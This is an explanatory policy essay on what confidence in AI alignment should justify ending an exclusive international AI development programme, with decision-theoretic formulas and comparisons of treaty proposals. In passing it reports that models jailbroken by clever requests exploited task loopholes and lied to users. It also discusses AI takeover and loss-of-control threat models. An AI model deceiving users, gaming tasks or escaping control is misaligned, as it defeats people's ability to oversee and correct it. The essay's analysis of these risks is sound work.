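# How Much Evidence of AI Alignment Should End Exclusive Development

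## What ending an exclusive AI programme would decide

Under an exclusive AI programme, only one international body may develop the most advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers have proposed such a body since at least 2023, mostly out of fear that companies and states racing one another will build something they cannot control. None exists as of December 2026. If governments did create one, they would eventually have to decide whether to let other developers back in, and how sure they should be beforehand that this was safe.

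They could get that decision wrong in two ways. They could let others in before anyone knew how to control the resulting systems, which might cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. Or they could keep others out for years after the danger had passed, and the world would go without what those developers would have made. How much evidence they should ask for depends on how bad each mistake would be, and people disagree a good deal about that.

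### What alignment means

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. That last condition is the hard one to meet. Developers can correct a system whose mistakes they can spot, but they would have much less control over superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at essentially all cognitive tasks, because they could no longer check most of its work.

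An automated training process produces an AI model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers, sometimes trillions, so engineers do not write that behaviour line by line (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Nobody can inspect those numbers and say with certainty why a model did what it did, or change them to give it a particular goal.

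Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. They point out that users could get forbidden output from 2025 models with cleverly worded requests, and that models exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users, although developers tried to prevent it. They argue that if developers cannot fix these comparatively easy problems, they are unlikely to fix the harder ones in time. This does not necessarily follow, because a company may leave a flaw unfixed because its customers tolerate it, and a programme under no commercial pressure might fix it. But the hope that such a programme could do better is not grounds for confidence today.

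### Why some people want a single developer

The case for exclusive development begins with competition, because a developer that slows down to work on safety loses ground to one that does not. Even people who fear the technology therefore keep building it. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An exclusive programme would have no rivals, so it could take more time to work on safety.

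In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) discuss how to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. They think auditing a system once it is finished, as many proposals would, is too late because the system might gain dangerous abilities during training. They argue that somebody has to watch the training and be able to abort it, and conclude that this requires one secure facility and a worldwide moratorium on AGI development elsewhere. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would stay lawful.

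*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, makes a more hesitant case for a project run by a coalition of mostly democratic countries led by the United States. A draft treaty is attached. The project's main attraction is "at least a short-term monopoly", which would give it room to pause for a few months at a time while AI was improving very fast, and would make it easier to protect models from theft. The note also lists bureaucracy, less innovation, and too much power in one place as risks.

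Some people who want a ban do not want a consortium. Scher and colleagues consider a joint global project but reject it because nobody, including an international body, would know how to align superintelligence. They would have nobody build it for now. Their plan is a halt without an exclusive developer, but it still raises the problem of when to lift the restrictions. *AI 2040*, by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, also describes a plan without an exclusive developer, so there would be no monopoly to end. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan has several companies in several countries scaling up slowly under a verified agreement.

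### What opening would permit

Exclusivity is the rule that only one international body may develop AI above a set level. Opening means ending that rule, so other developers may lawfully build such systems. Governments could still license and inspect them.

How much opening the programme would change depends on how much computation outsiders could already use to train a model. Proposals usually set that limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in a training run. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴. Forethought suggests 10²⁷, a thousand times higher, and would let members exceed it if the project approved and inspectors could verify that the new model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which people could download in 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴. The lower limit would bar outsiders from training a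 model like that one, while the higher limit would allow it.

Opening also differs from deployment, in which the consortium uses its own system. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that member states might one day deploy the consortium's general-purpose systems and share the profits, but they do not propose lifting the ban on outside developers when that happens. So people could enjoy many of the benefits of advanced AI under exclusivity, and staying closed would deprive them only of the rest.

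The two decisions also call for different evidence. To deploy a system, the consortium has to be confident about that one system, which it built and can monitor. Before it opens development to others, it has to be confident that the available alignment methods will prevent catastrophe when applied by developers it did not choose, some of them hurried or careless. The consortium could therefore reasonably deploy its own system years before opening development.

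Governments have not come close to creating such a body. In late November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that a day later he asked the Security Council for common methods of evaluating and verifying those risks. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating the most capable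 models, but it also states that no single actor, international organisations included, can manage all the risks alone, which is hard to reconcile with an exclusive programme.

### How the proposals would end

The comparison also includes *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan for keeping anyone from building superintelligence until people can control it. Andrea Miotti, who also co-wrote the MAGIC paper, discussed the plan in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Another text in the comparison is the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence public appeal that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, launched in October 2025. Some of the five proposals rely on evidence about safety, some on somebody's consent, and some on a date.

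| Proposal | Terms for ending the restriction | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues (2023) | No terms | None |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | At least 20 years without superintelligence | Date, as a minimum |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | A record of solved alignment problems, consensus on methods, misuse controls, a monitored project; agreement of the governing council | Evidence and consent |
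| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Evidence and consent |
| Forethought (2026) | Definitive terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first | Date, with consent by vote |

The MAGIC paper's rule about evidence covers when the consortium may continue building models, but not when outsiders may start. The consortium would first build provably safe models that match existing ones. If that worked, it would slowly build more capable ones. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop building and wait for "new evidence and breakthroughs". Read literally, the proposal would never end the monopoly. Success would lead to stronger systems inside the consortium, and Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the computing limit as algorithms improved, so the ban would cover smaller and smaller training runs.

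Scher and colleagues give more detailed conditions for ending restrictions, though they stress that the specifics remain open to debate. Restrictions might end once there was a strong field of alignment research with "a years-long track record of successfully solving alignment-related problems", an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues expect all this to take a long time, potentially decades.

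The track record requirement is odd because the agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so researchers would have to earn their track record mostly on systems far weaker than the ones they were asking permission to build. The last condition on the list is also odd because it means that the halt might give way to a single supervised project, so exclusive development could begin when MIRI's restrictions end. Scher and colleagues do not specify whether anyone else could build alongside that project.

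The Statement on Superintelligence is much shorter. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives its full text, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public buy-in and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep the result under control. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* reported the launch on 22 October, and by late 2025 the statement had tens of thousands of signatures. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

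The appeal's signatories probably did not all have the same exit condition in mind, so its wording leaves a great deal to settle later. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the appeal as a demand for adequate safety measures and denied that it was a ban in the usual sense. Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which is a far higher bar than consensus that a project will go safely. The actor Stephen Fry saw no need to pursue superintelligence at all.

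**Consent.** The Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning for the prohibition on superintelligence, released a US poll with the statement. In the poll, 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated the last result when he said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Some respondents who didn't endorse the status quo may have had no view, and declining to endorse it is not the same as opposing a race. The 64% figure is more useful because it measures support for requiring scientific agreement on safety, but it doesn't establish how much of the public would have to agree for there to be "strong buy-in", or whether the publics of other countries would count.

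Under both draft treaties, changing the terms depends on the consent of governments. MIRI's agreement would last indefinitely, and amending it would require consensus on an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep the restrictions in place however good the evidence of alignment became. Amending Forethought's treaty would take two thirds of the votes, and the United States would hold 52%, enough to block a change by itself but not to pass one.

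Consent and evidence can arrive at different times. A public tired of waiting might accept opening before it was safe, and a government that profits from the monopoly might refuse long after it was. Where a proposal requires both, as the statement does, refusing consent can delay opening after the evidence is in, but early consent cannot bring it forward.

*A Narrow Path* aims for its safeguards to hold for 20 years, which doesn't imply that superintelligence would be safe after that. The plan leaves developing a proper science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, to its final phase, after international institutions have become stable. MIRI's draft agreement sets dates only for review conferences, with the first three years after the agreement takes effect and another every three years after that.

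Forethought's deadline is the only one of these that forces a decision. The treaty is an interim arrangement, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, and definitive terms are due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner. If AGI arrived in 2030, for example, the deadline would fall in 2035 whether or not anyone had solved alignment. Members might disagree about whether AGI had arrived. The draft defines it as AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people do, and an expert committee would rule on the matter if necessary. The draft doesn't specify the definitive terms, which could open development or renew the monopoly. It defines "safe" as extensively tested to minimise loss of control and unable to help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans, but that definition applies to the project's own models and doesn't determine when outsiders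 may build.

### The missing number

None of these exit terms comes with a probability. Scher and colleagues come closest when they call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. By that standard, 90% confidence in survival would not justify lifting the restrictions, but they do not say whether 99% or 99.99% would. They add that societies take stringent measures against risks hundreds of times less likely, which means risks below 0.1%, and give nuclear power as an example. This hints at how strict they would be, but they do not derive a threshold from it.

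Terms like "consensus" cannot replace a probability of safety, because they describe how many people agree, not how confident they are. If 95% of alignment researchers each thought opening was 70% likely to be safe, the consensus would be broad but would be a terrible reason to open. If instead 70% of them thought opening was 99.9% likely to be safe and the rest were unsure, the consensus would be weaker, but the case for opening might be stronger. Deciding whether either would suffice requires comparing the loss from a catastrophe with the loss from waiting. Together, these determine the break-even confidence, which is the probability of safety at which opening and staying closed have equal expected losses.

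## Two ways to be wrong and the confidence they require

A government voting on whether to open AI development would not know whether opening it was safe. It could open development or keep it exclusive, and opening could be safe or unsafe, so the vote has four possible outcomes.

| | Opening is safe | Opening is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Open now | Correct: no loss | Premature opening: loss L |
| Stay closed until the next review | Prolonged exclusivity: loss D | Correct: no loss |

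L is the loss from a catastrophe, and D is the loss from staying closed until the next review. The bottom-right zero is a harmless simplification. People might miss out on something useful during the wait even if opening would have ended badly, but governments can still enter zero if they subtract that loss from L. This works because, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) pointed out in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, a choice between two acts depends only on the difference between their results in each state of the world.

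### Deriving the break-even confidence

Suppose for now that staying closed carries no risk of catastrophe, and let p be the probability that opening is safe. Governments that open lose L with probability 1 − p, so their expected loss is (1 − p)L. Governments that stay closed lose D with probability p, so their expected loss is pD. The two options are equally good when

(1 − p)L = pD.

Multiplying out the left side gives L − pL = pD, so L = p(L + D). Dividing by L + D gives the break-even confidence:

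p = L / (L + D).

If governments are more confident than this, opening has the lower expected loss. Equivalently, the odds that opening is safe must be better than L to D. The loss ratios below are illustrations, not estimates.

| L compared with D | Break-even confidence | Highest tolerable chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

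The last two confidence levels look almost the same, but the tolerable chance of catastrophe is ten times smaller in the bottom row, and gathering enough evidence to reach that level could be far harder.

The formula can also be used to infer how much worse than waiting someone must consider extinction if they refuse to open at a given confidence. If waiting is riskless, anyone who agrees with Scher and colleagues that a 10% chance of extinction is too high must think that extinction is more than nine times as bad as waiting until the next review, which hardly anyone would deny. If they also refuse to open at 99.9% confidence, they must think it is more than 999 times as bad, and to defend that they would have to say something about how bad the wait is.

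High stakes alone do not justify a strict threshold, because the threshold depends only on the ratio between L and D. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) makes this point about criminal trials. Higher stakes make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals worse. If both harms grow by the same factor, the right standard of proof stays the same, so how much the accused stands to lose cannot by itself justify the strict criminal standard, although courts often cite it. Likewise, someone who expects advanced AI either to cure most diseases or to kill everyone has a large L and a large D, and needs to compare them.

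Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, applied the same asymmetry to alignment research without putting numbers on it. Worley argued that wrongly dismissing an alignment scheme that would have worked does comparatively little harm, while wrongly trusting one that fails does astronomical harm, so researchers should prefer the first mistake, all else being equal. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how strong the preference should be, and a government that did everything possible to avoid the second mistake would never end exclusive development.

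Worley also assumes that outcomes cluster at total success and existential failure, which suits a two-column table. If recoverable disasters are also likely, the table needs more columns, and governments have to multiply the difference in each column by its probability and add the results. Suppose opening has a 95% chance of going well, a 4.5% chance of a recoverable disaster ten times as bad as the wait, and a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe 100 times as bad. The expected loss from opening is 0.45D + 0.5D, or 0.95D, and the expected loss from staying closed is also 0.95D. In this made-up case, governments break even only when they are 99.5% sure of avoiding catastrophe, whereas under the two-column table they could have opened at 99%.

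### When staying closed is risky too

Staying closed would not really be riskless. The consortium could lose control of its own system, or a state could secretly build one. Governments therefore have to compare two chances of catastrophe, one if development opens now and one if it stays closed until the next review. Call them r(open) and r(closed). The expected loss from opening is r(open) × L. The expected loss from staying closed is r(closed) × L + D, since everybody pays for the wait whatever happens. Opening is better when

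r(open) × L < r(closed) × L + D,

or, after subtracting r(closed) × L from both sides,

(r(open) − r(closed)) × L < D.

The difference in brackets is the added risk, so the rule is to open when the added risk times L is less than D. If r(closed) is zero and L is ten times D, the break-even confidence is 90%, compared with 91% under the earlier formula. The results differ because D now counts in both columns, so L has to be the full loss from a catastrophe rather than the net loss. When L is 100 times D, the results differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

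The decision can reverse when governments count only the risk that opening adds. Suppose the loss ratio is 100 to 1 and the chance of catastrophe is 5% if governments open and 4.5% if they don't. Opening adds half a percentage point of risk, an expected loss of 0.5D. That is less than the D they lose by staying closed, so they should open even though they are only 95% confident that opening is safe. If the chances are instead 2% and 0.2%, opening adds 1.8 points, an expected loss of 1.8D, so they should stay closed. The total risk is lower in the second case, but staying closed reduces it by more.

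Many people would be unwilling to open development if that carried a 5% chance of catastrophe. Staying closed would still carry a 4.5% chance, but there might be a third option. If most of that 4.5% comes from the consortium's own research, governments could halt the research too, which is roughly what Scher and colleagues want. The rule compares only opening with staying closed, so it doesn't show when both are bad.

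The risk of staying closed also includes the risk of opening later. Suppose governments wait three years, nobody learns anything new about alignment, and they then open at the same 5% risk. They have postponed the danger without reducing it, so the added risk is zero. But people get three more years of life before a possible catastrophe, and governments should subtract the value of those years from D. Waiting lowers the risk only if somebody uses the time to make opening safer, or if governments would keep refusing to open while it remained dangerous. Governments therefore need some idea of what their successors would do at the next review.

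D covers one review period because a single vote decides only that period. Suppose L is 1,000 times what the world loses from one closed year. A one-year wait is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. A three-year wait, the interval between review conferences in MIRI's draft agreement, has to lower it by more than 0.3. Opponents of exclusivity could inflate D by counting everything the world would lose under a permanent ban. Supporters could overstate the benefit of waiting by assuming that one more period would remove the whole risk when it would remove only a small part. D should include some later losses if voting to stay closed now would make it harder to open next time.

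### Significance levels and expert votes

Break-even confidence is a probability that opening is safe, given the evidence. A significance level, by contrast, is the probability that a test would give a passing result if the methods were unsafe. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, separates the two with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A test's significance level affects that ratio but contains no information about the prior odds.

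For example, suppose researchers have proposed 400 alignment methods and only 20 of them work. A test at the 5% significance level would pass 19 of the 380 that don't. If it also passes all 20 that do, then 39 methods pass, and each has about a 51% chance of working. A government that took "significant at 5%" to mean 95% confidence would end exclusive development far too early.

The share of experts who favour opening is no better a substitute, because a vote to open also depends on how bad the voter thinks each mistake would be. Suppose two researchers both put the probability of safety at 98%. One considers a catastrophe 20 times as bad as waiting, so her break-even confidence is about 95% and she votes to open. The other considers it 200 times as bad, so his is about 99.5% and he votes to stay closed. A newspaper could report their split vote as a disagreement about whether AI is safe,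 even though they gave the same probability.

### Who decides how sure is sure enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists could not avoid judgements of this kind. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on "how serious a mistake would be", which is an ethical question. People would demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic test would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously put the question to themselves in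 that form.

He linked the argument to significance levels, which he said researchers had adopted by convention without much justification. He said that someone who uses the 5% level will be wrong once in twenty times over the long run. This is imprecise, because 5% is the error rate only among hypotheses that are false, but his argument does not depend on this claim.

Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. They should report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The hypothesis that the batch is safe doesn't specify whether doctors will give it to children or vets will give it to pet monkeys, and a probability of safety high enough for the monkeys might be too low for the children. A scientist who accepts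 or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will get at least one of these decisions wrong. Using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for the monkeys. If the scientist reports a single probability, the doctor and the vet can each weigh it against the consequences of a mistake in their own case.

A finding about alignment would likewise inform at least two decisions: whether to deploy and whether to open development. A scientific panel that declared alignment "solved" would be choosing one standard for both. If it instead reported 98% confidence, the consortium and the governments could each compare that figure with their own break-even confidence. Ministers would then have to defend their view of L and D in public, as they should.

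Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, and that accepting this hypothesis still requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looked little like real science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a degree of confirmation. Rudner's objection matters most when the threshold is high. A panel might easily agree that the probability is above 95%, but at a loss ratio of 500 to 1 the vote depends on whether the panel reports 99% or 99.9%, and the evidence may not settle which figure is right.

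Some statisticians in Jeffrey's day thought that scientists often had no grounds for stating a probability. For such cases, Abraham Wald had proposed a rule called minimax, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If waiting carries no risk and L is greater than D, minimax keeps development closed whatever the evidence, because no test can rule out the worst case. Jeffrey thought the rule suited a world in which nature was a malevolent opponent. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said that nobody had explained when.

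In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas gave a more practical reason to doubt that scientists can provide a value-free number. "Inductive risk" is Carl Hempel's name for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argued that scientists run this risk long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, classify ambiguous observations, and interpret the results. In animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, some of the unexposed animals get cancer too, so researchers have to decide how large an excess among the exposed animals counts as an effect. For any given experiment, a stricter significance level means fewer false alarms but more missed harms. Reducing both requires a better experiment, such as one with more animals. The officials who later use the result may never hear about these choices,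 in which case they cannot correct for them.

People who test AI systems make similar choices. When a model gives a misleading answer, a tester may have to decide whether it was a mistake or an attempt to deceive. A tester who worries more about opening development too early might record deception, while one who worries more about keeping it exclusive too long might record a mistake. A probability of 98% reported to a minister could depend on hundreds of these decisions.

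Douglas, however, does not let values count as evidence. A scientist may demand stronger proof because an error would be terrible, but may not treat a hypothesis as false because its truth would be inconvenient. Philosophers still disagree about Rudner's argument. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right to fault it, then rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that some trade-offs in research have no formal solution, and on those grounds defend it against Brian MacGillivray, who wants risk assessment to stay value-free. Jeffrey's division of labour still seems the better aim for a consortium, even if nobody can achieve it fully. A panel that reports a probability and lists the doubtful calls behind it gives ministers something they can question,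 unlike one that simply announces that AI is safe.

### Standards of proof in law

In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan derived the same threshold for criminal trials. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* sets out his reasoning. Let P be the probability that the defendant is guilty, Di the harm of convicting an innocent person and Dg the harm of acquitting a guilty one. A jury should convict if P × Dg is greater than (1 − P) × Di, or equivalently if

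P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di).

Replacing guilt with safety, Di with L, and Dg with D turns the right-hand side into L/(L + D). A jury that considers a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should require about 91% confidence. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the usual standard in American civil cases.

Kaplan also asked why courts don't give jurors a figure such as 99.5%. Part of his answer was that it would sound like an instruction to tolerate one wrongful conviction in 200. Governments might be just as reluctant to publish an exit threshold of 99%, because they would be admitting that they would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe. This may be one reason the existing proposals leave the number out.

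Agreeing on the number would be difficult too. According to *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, legal scholars have worked on this approach for more than half a century and still disagree about how to value the four outcomes of a trial, and even about which equations to use. A consortium would also lack the courts' long experience of both kinds of error, since its members would be arguing about a catastrophe that nobody had seen.

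Kaplow objects that standards of this kind take people's behaviour as given, when the standard of proof affects what people do before they reach a court. A lower standard deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones, because people worry that a court might punish them by mistake. A doctor, for instance, might turn away high-risk patients. The best standard therefore depends on how many harmful acts it would deter and how many harmless ones it would discourage, and the probability that the defendant is guilty does not determine it. Kaplow shows in *Burden of Proof*, and with a formal model in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (2012), that demanding stronger proof can even lead to more wrongful punishments. If the police investigate only after a crime, a higher standard deters fewer crimes, which leads to more investigations and more chances to punish the wrong person.

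Kaplow does not extend the objection to every legal decision. When an authority only permits or forbids future conduct, as in licensing a driver or a nuclear power plant, he recommends forbidding the activity if the odds that it is harmful exceed the loss from wrongly forbidding it divided by the gain from rightly forbidding it. This rule is much like the break-even formula. Under it, regulators may be right to refuse a nuclear plant a licence over a small probability of disaster. Opening development looks like a licensing decision, but Kaplow also describes mixed cases, such as drug approval. There the standard determines both which drugs reach patients and which ones companies develop, so the authority has to add the two sets of effects together.

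### States deciding whether to join

An exit threshold would be a mixed case, because states would consider it when deciding whether to join. Kaplow wrote about defendants and licence applicants, but his reasoning also applies to states. If the treaty required 99.9% confidence before ending exclusive development, a country with leading AI companies might expect the ban to last for decades and stay out.

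A stricter threshold could then make the world less safe. Suppose, for illustration, that such a country would join if the exit threshold were 99% but not if it were 99.9%, and that its absence would raise the chance of catastrophe during the closed years from 1% to 3%. If governments open as soon as they reach the threshold, the stricter one lowers the risk at opening from 1% to 0.1%. That reduction of 0.9 percentage points is smaller than the two-point increase from the country staying out.

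A stricter threshold might instead attract a state that wanted to join mainly to stop its rivals from building superintelligence, since it would get little from a ban that might soon end. States with no advanced AI companies would give up less by joining and might care more about who ran the consortium. The net effect depends on which states are undecided and why.

If outside developers thought they could meet the threshold, they would have a reason to pay for alignment research, much as the prospect of approval gives drug companies a reason to run trials. They would also have a reason to make their results look better than they were. If they thought no evidence would be enough, they would have little reason to do the research.

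These effects depend on states believing that the threshold will hold. By the time of a review, the members will already have joined, so a government that wants to keep development exclusive may see little point in honouring a promise made to attract them. A country considering whether to join would anticipate this. For example, the American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft would give a third country little reason to rely on a promise to open at 99%.

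## The cost of opening too early

Opening is premature if the available alignment methods would fail to prevent catastrophe once other developers could legally build. This depends on whether the methods work, regardless of how strong the evidence for them looked. A government could be 99.9% confident in the methods and still open prematurely, though its decision might have been reasonable. If a government opened on a hunch and the methods worked, the opening would not have been premature, but other governments should not follow its example.

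Catastrophe here covers human extinction, permanent loss of control to AI systems, and attacks or accidents that kill a large share of humanity. Opening development could lead to these in several ways, some of which don't involve an alignment failure.

### Routes from opening to catastrophe

Alignment methods that work on weak systems may not work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only at capability levels where humanity could not recover from a failure, so nobody could solve them by trial and error. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations of models. But according to the notes to a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even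 chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

The consortium's test results would therefore be weak evidence about whether its methods work on systems more capable than those it tested. Opening would let outsiders develop such systems unless their licences forbade it.

Alignment methods may take time or make a system perform worse, which gives developers a reason to skip them. Companies already face a similar choice about security. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's view that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he expects to take months and possibly a year. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he admitted that few people agree with him about stopping.

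The danger grows with the number of developers. Suppose 50 of them build advanced systems and each has a 98% chance of applying the methods properly. If their choices are independent, the chance that all 50 do so is about 36%. A single lapse would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, because the other 49 developers' well-behaved systems might help contain the bad one. Their ability to do so depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend.

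An aligned system can still serve malicious users, because it does what its developers and users intend, and some people intend harm. One developer can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but another may not, and anyone with a copy of a model can try to train the refusals away. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect that on the present course companies will openly release highly capable models, which would drastically increase the risk from people seeking biological weapons, for example. Scher and colleagues doubt that defenders could keep up. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could have working tools before the defences are ready.

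Barnett and Scher also rate the risks of several possible futures. They rate loss of control and misuse as "high" risks in a lightly regulated world and "low" risks under an internationally enforced halt. These ratings are their own judgements, without probabilities, and governments that opened development could regulate it more strictly than in the lightly regulated world. But their list of risks also includes war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule, and alignment would not prevent either.

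A scientific panel could be right that alignment is solved, and opening development could still be dangerous. Suppose the panel is 99% sure that the methods work on superintelligence. Suppose that, if they work, there is a 95% chance that developers use them or that others contain the lapses. Suppose that, if this also goes well, there is a 97% chance that nobody causes a catastrophe with an aligned system. The probability that opening is safe is then 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 91%. Complete certainty about the methods would raise it only to 92%. To raise it further, governments would have to reduce the risks from developers' lapses and from misuse.

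### What governments could undo

A loss is irreversible if no later decision can restore what people had before. Extinction is the clearest case, and a permanent loss of control is another. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. People might survive this, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many would die. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" when he joined the board.

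Other consequences of opening are hard but not impossible to undo. Nobody can unpublish a training method or recall every downloaded copy of a model. But using either requires chips, so governments that controlled enough chips could still limit the damage.

Governments could ban open development again in a day, but enforcing the ban would become harder every year. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, five years of open research would cut it 243-fold. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then have to come down to about 4 × 10²¹ to keep out the same capabilities, which is below the level at which MIRI's draft agreement begins to monitor training. A single discovery can make the requirement fall faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by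 itself. If somebody had already trained a dangerous system, inspectors would also have to control who ran it, as well as who trained new ones. Some of this progress would happen under exclusivity too, but the consortium could try to keep its methods secret.

Governments would also need a warning. Some respondents to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. That is plausible if problems develop slowly, but Christiano fears a much faster course, in which AI improves AI within months. He told Patel that developers might not notice problems in time, and that if they did slow down, others might steal their models or methods and carry on.

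If governments opened AI development, a new ban would be easiest to enforce soon afterward, when they would have the least reason to want one. A decision to stay closed is easier to reverse, because governments can still open development at the next review. Under precautionary standards, that difference is itself a reason for caution.

### Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

Published estimates vary widely, partly because people have answered different questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording and results of a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects figures from prominent individuals. Christiano has given one-year and three-year estimates, and EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports the three-year one.

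| Who | Outcome and period | Probability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment; no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* |
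| Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes human extinction | 10–20% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment researcher at Anthropic, 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% | Axios |
| Paul Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Patel |
| Paul Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover within three years if companies take no proactive steps | Near 50% | EconoTimes |

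*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly, and that estimates also depend on how fast people assume AI will advance and how they assume institutions will respond. Estimates also vary with who answers. At the public event at Harvard, the median answer beforehand fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and the question was worded a little differently.

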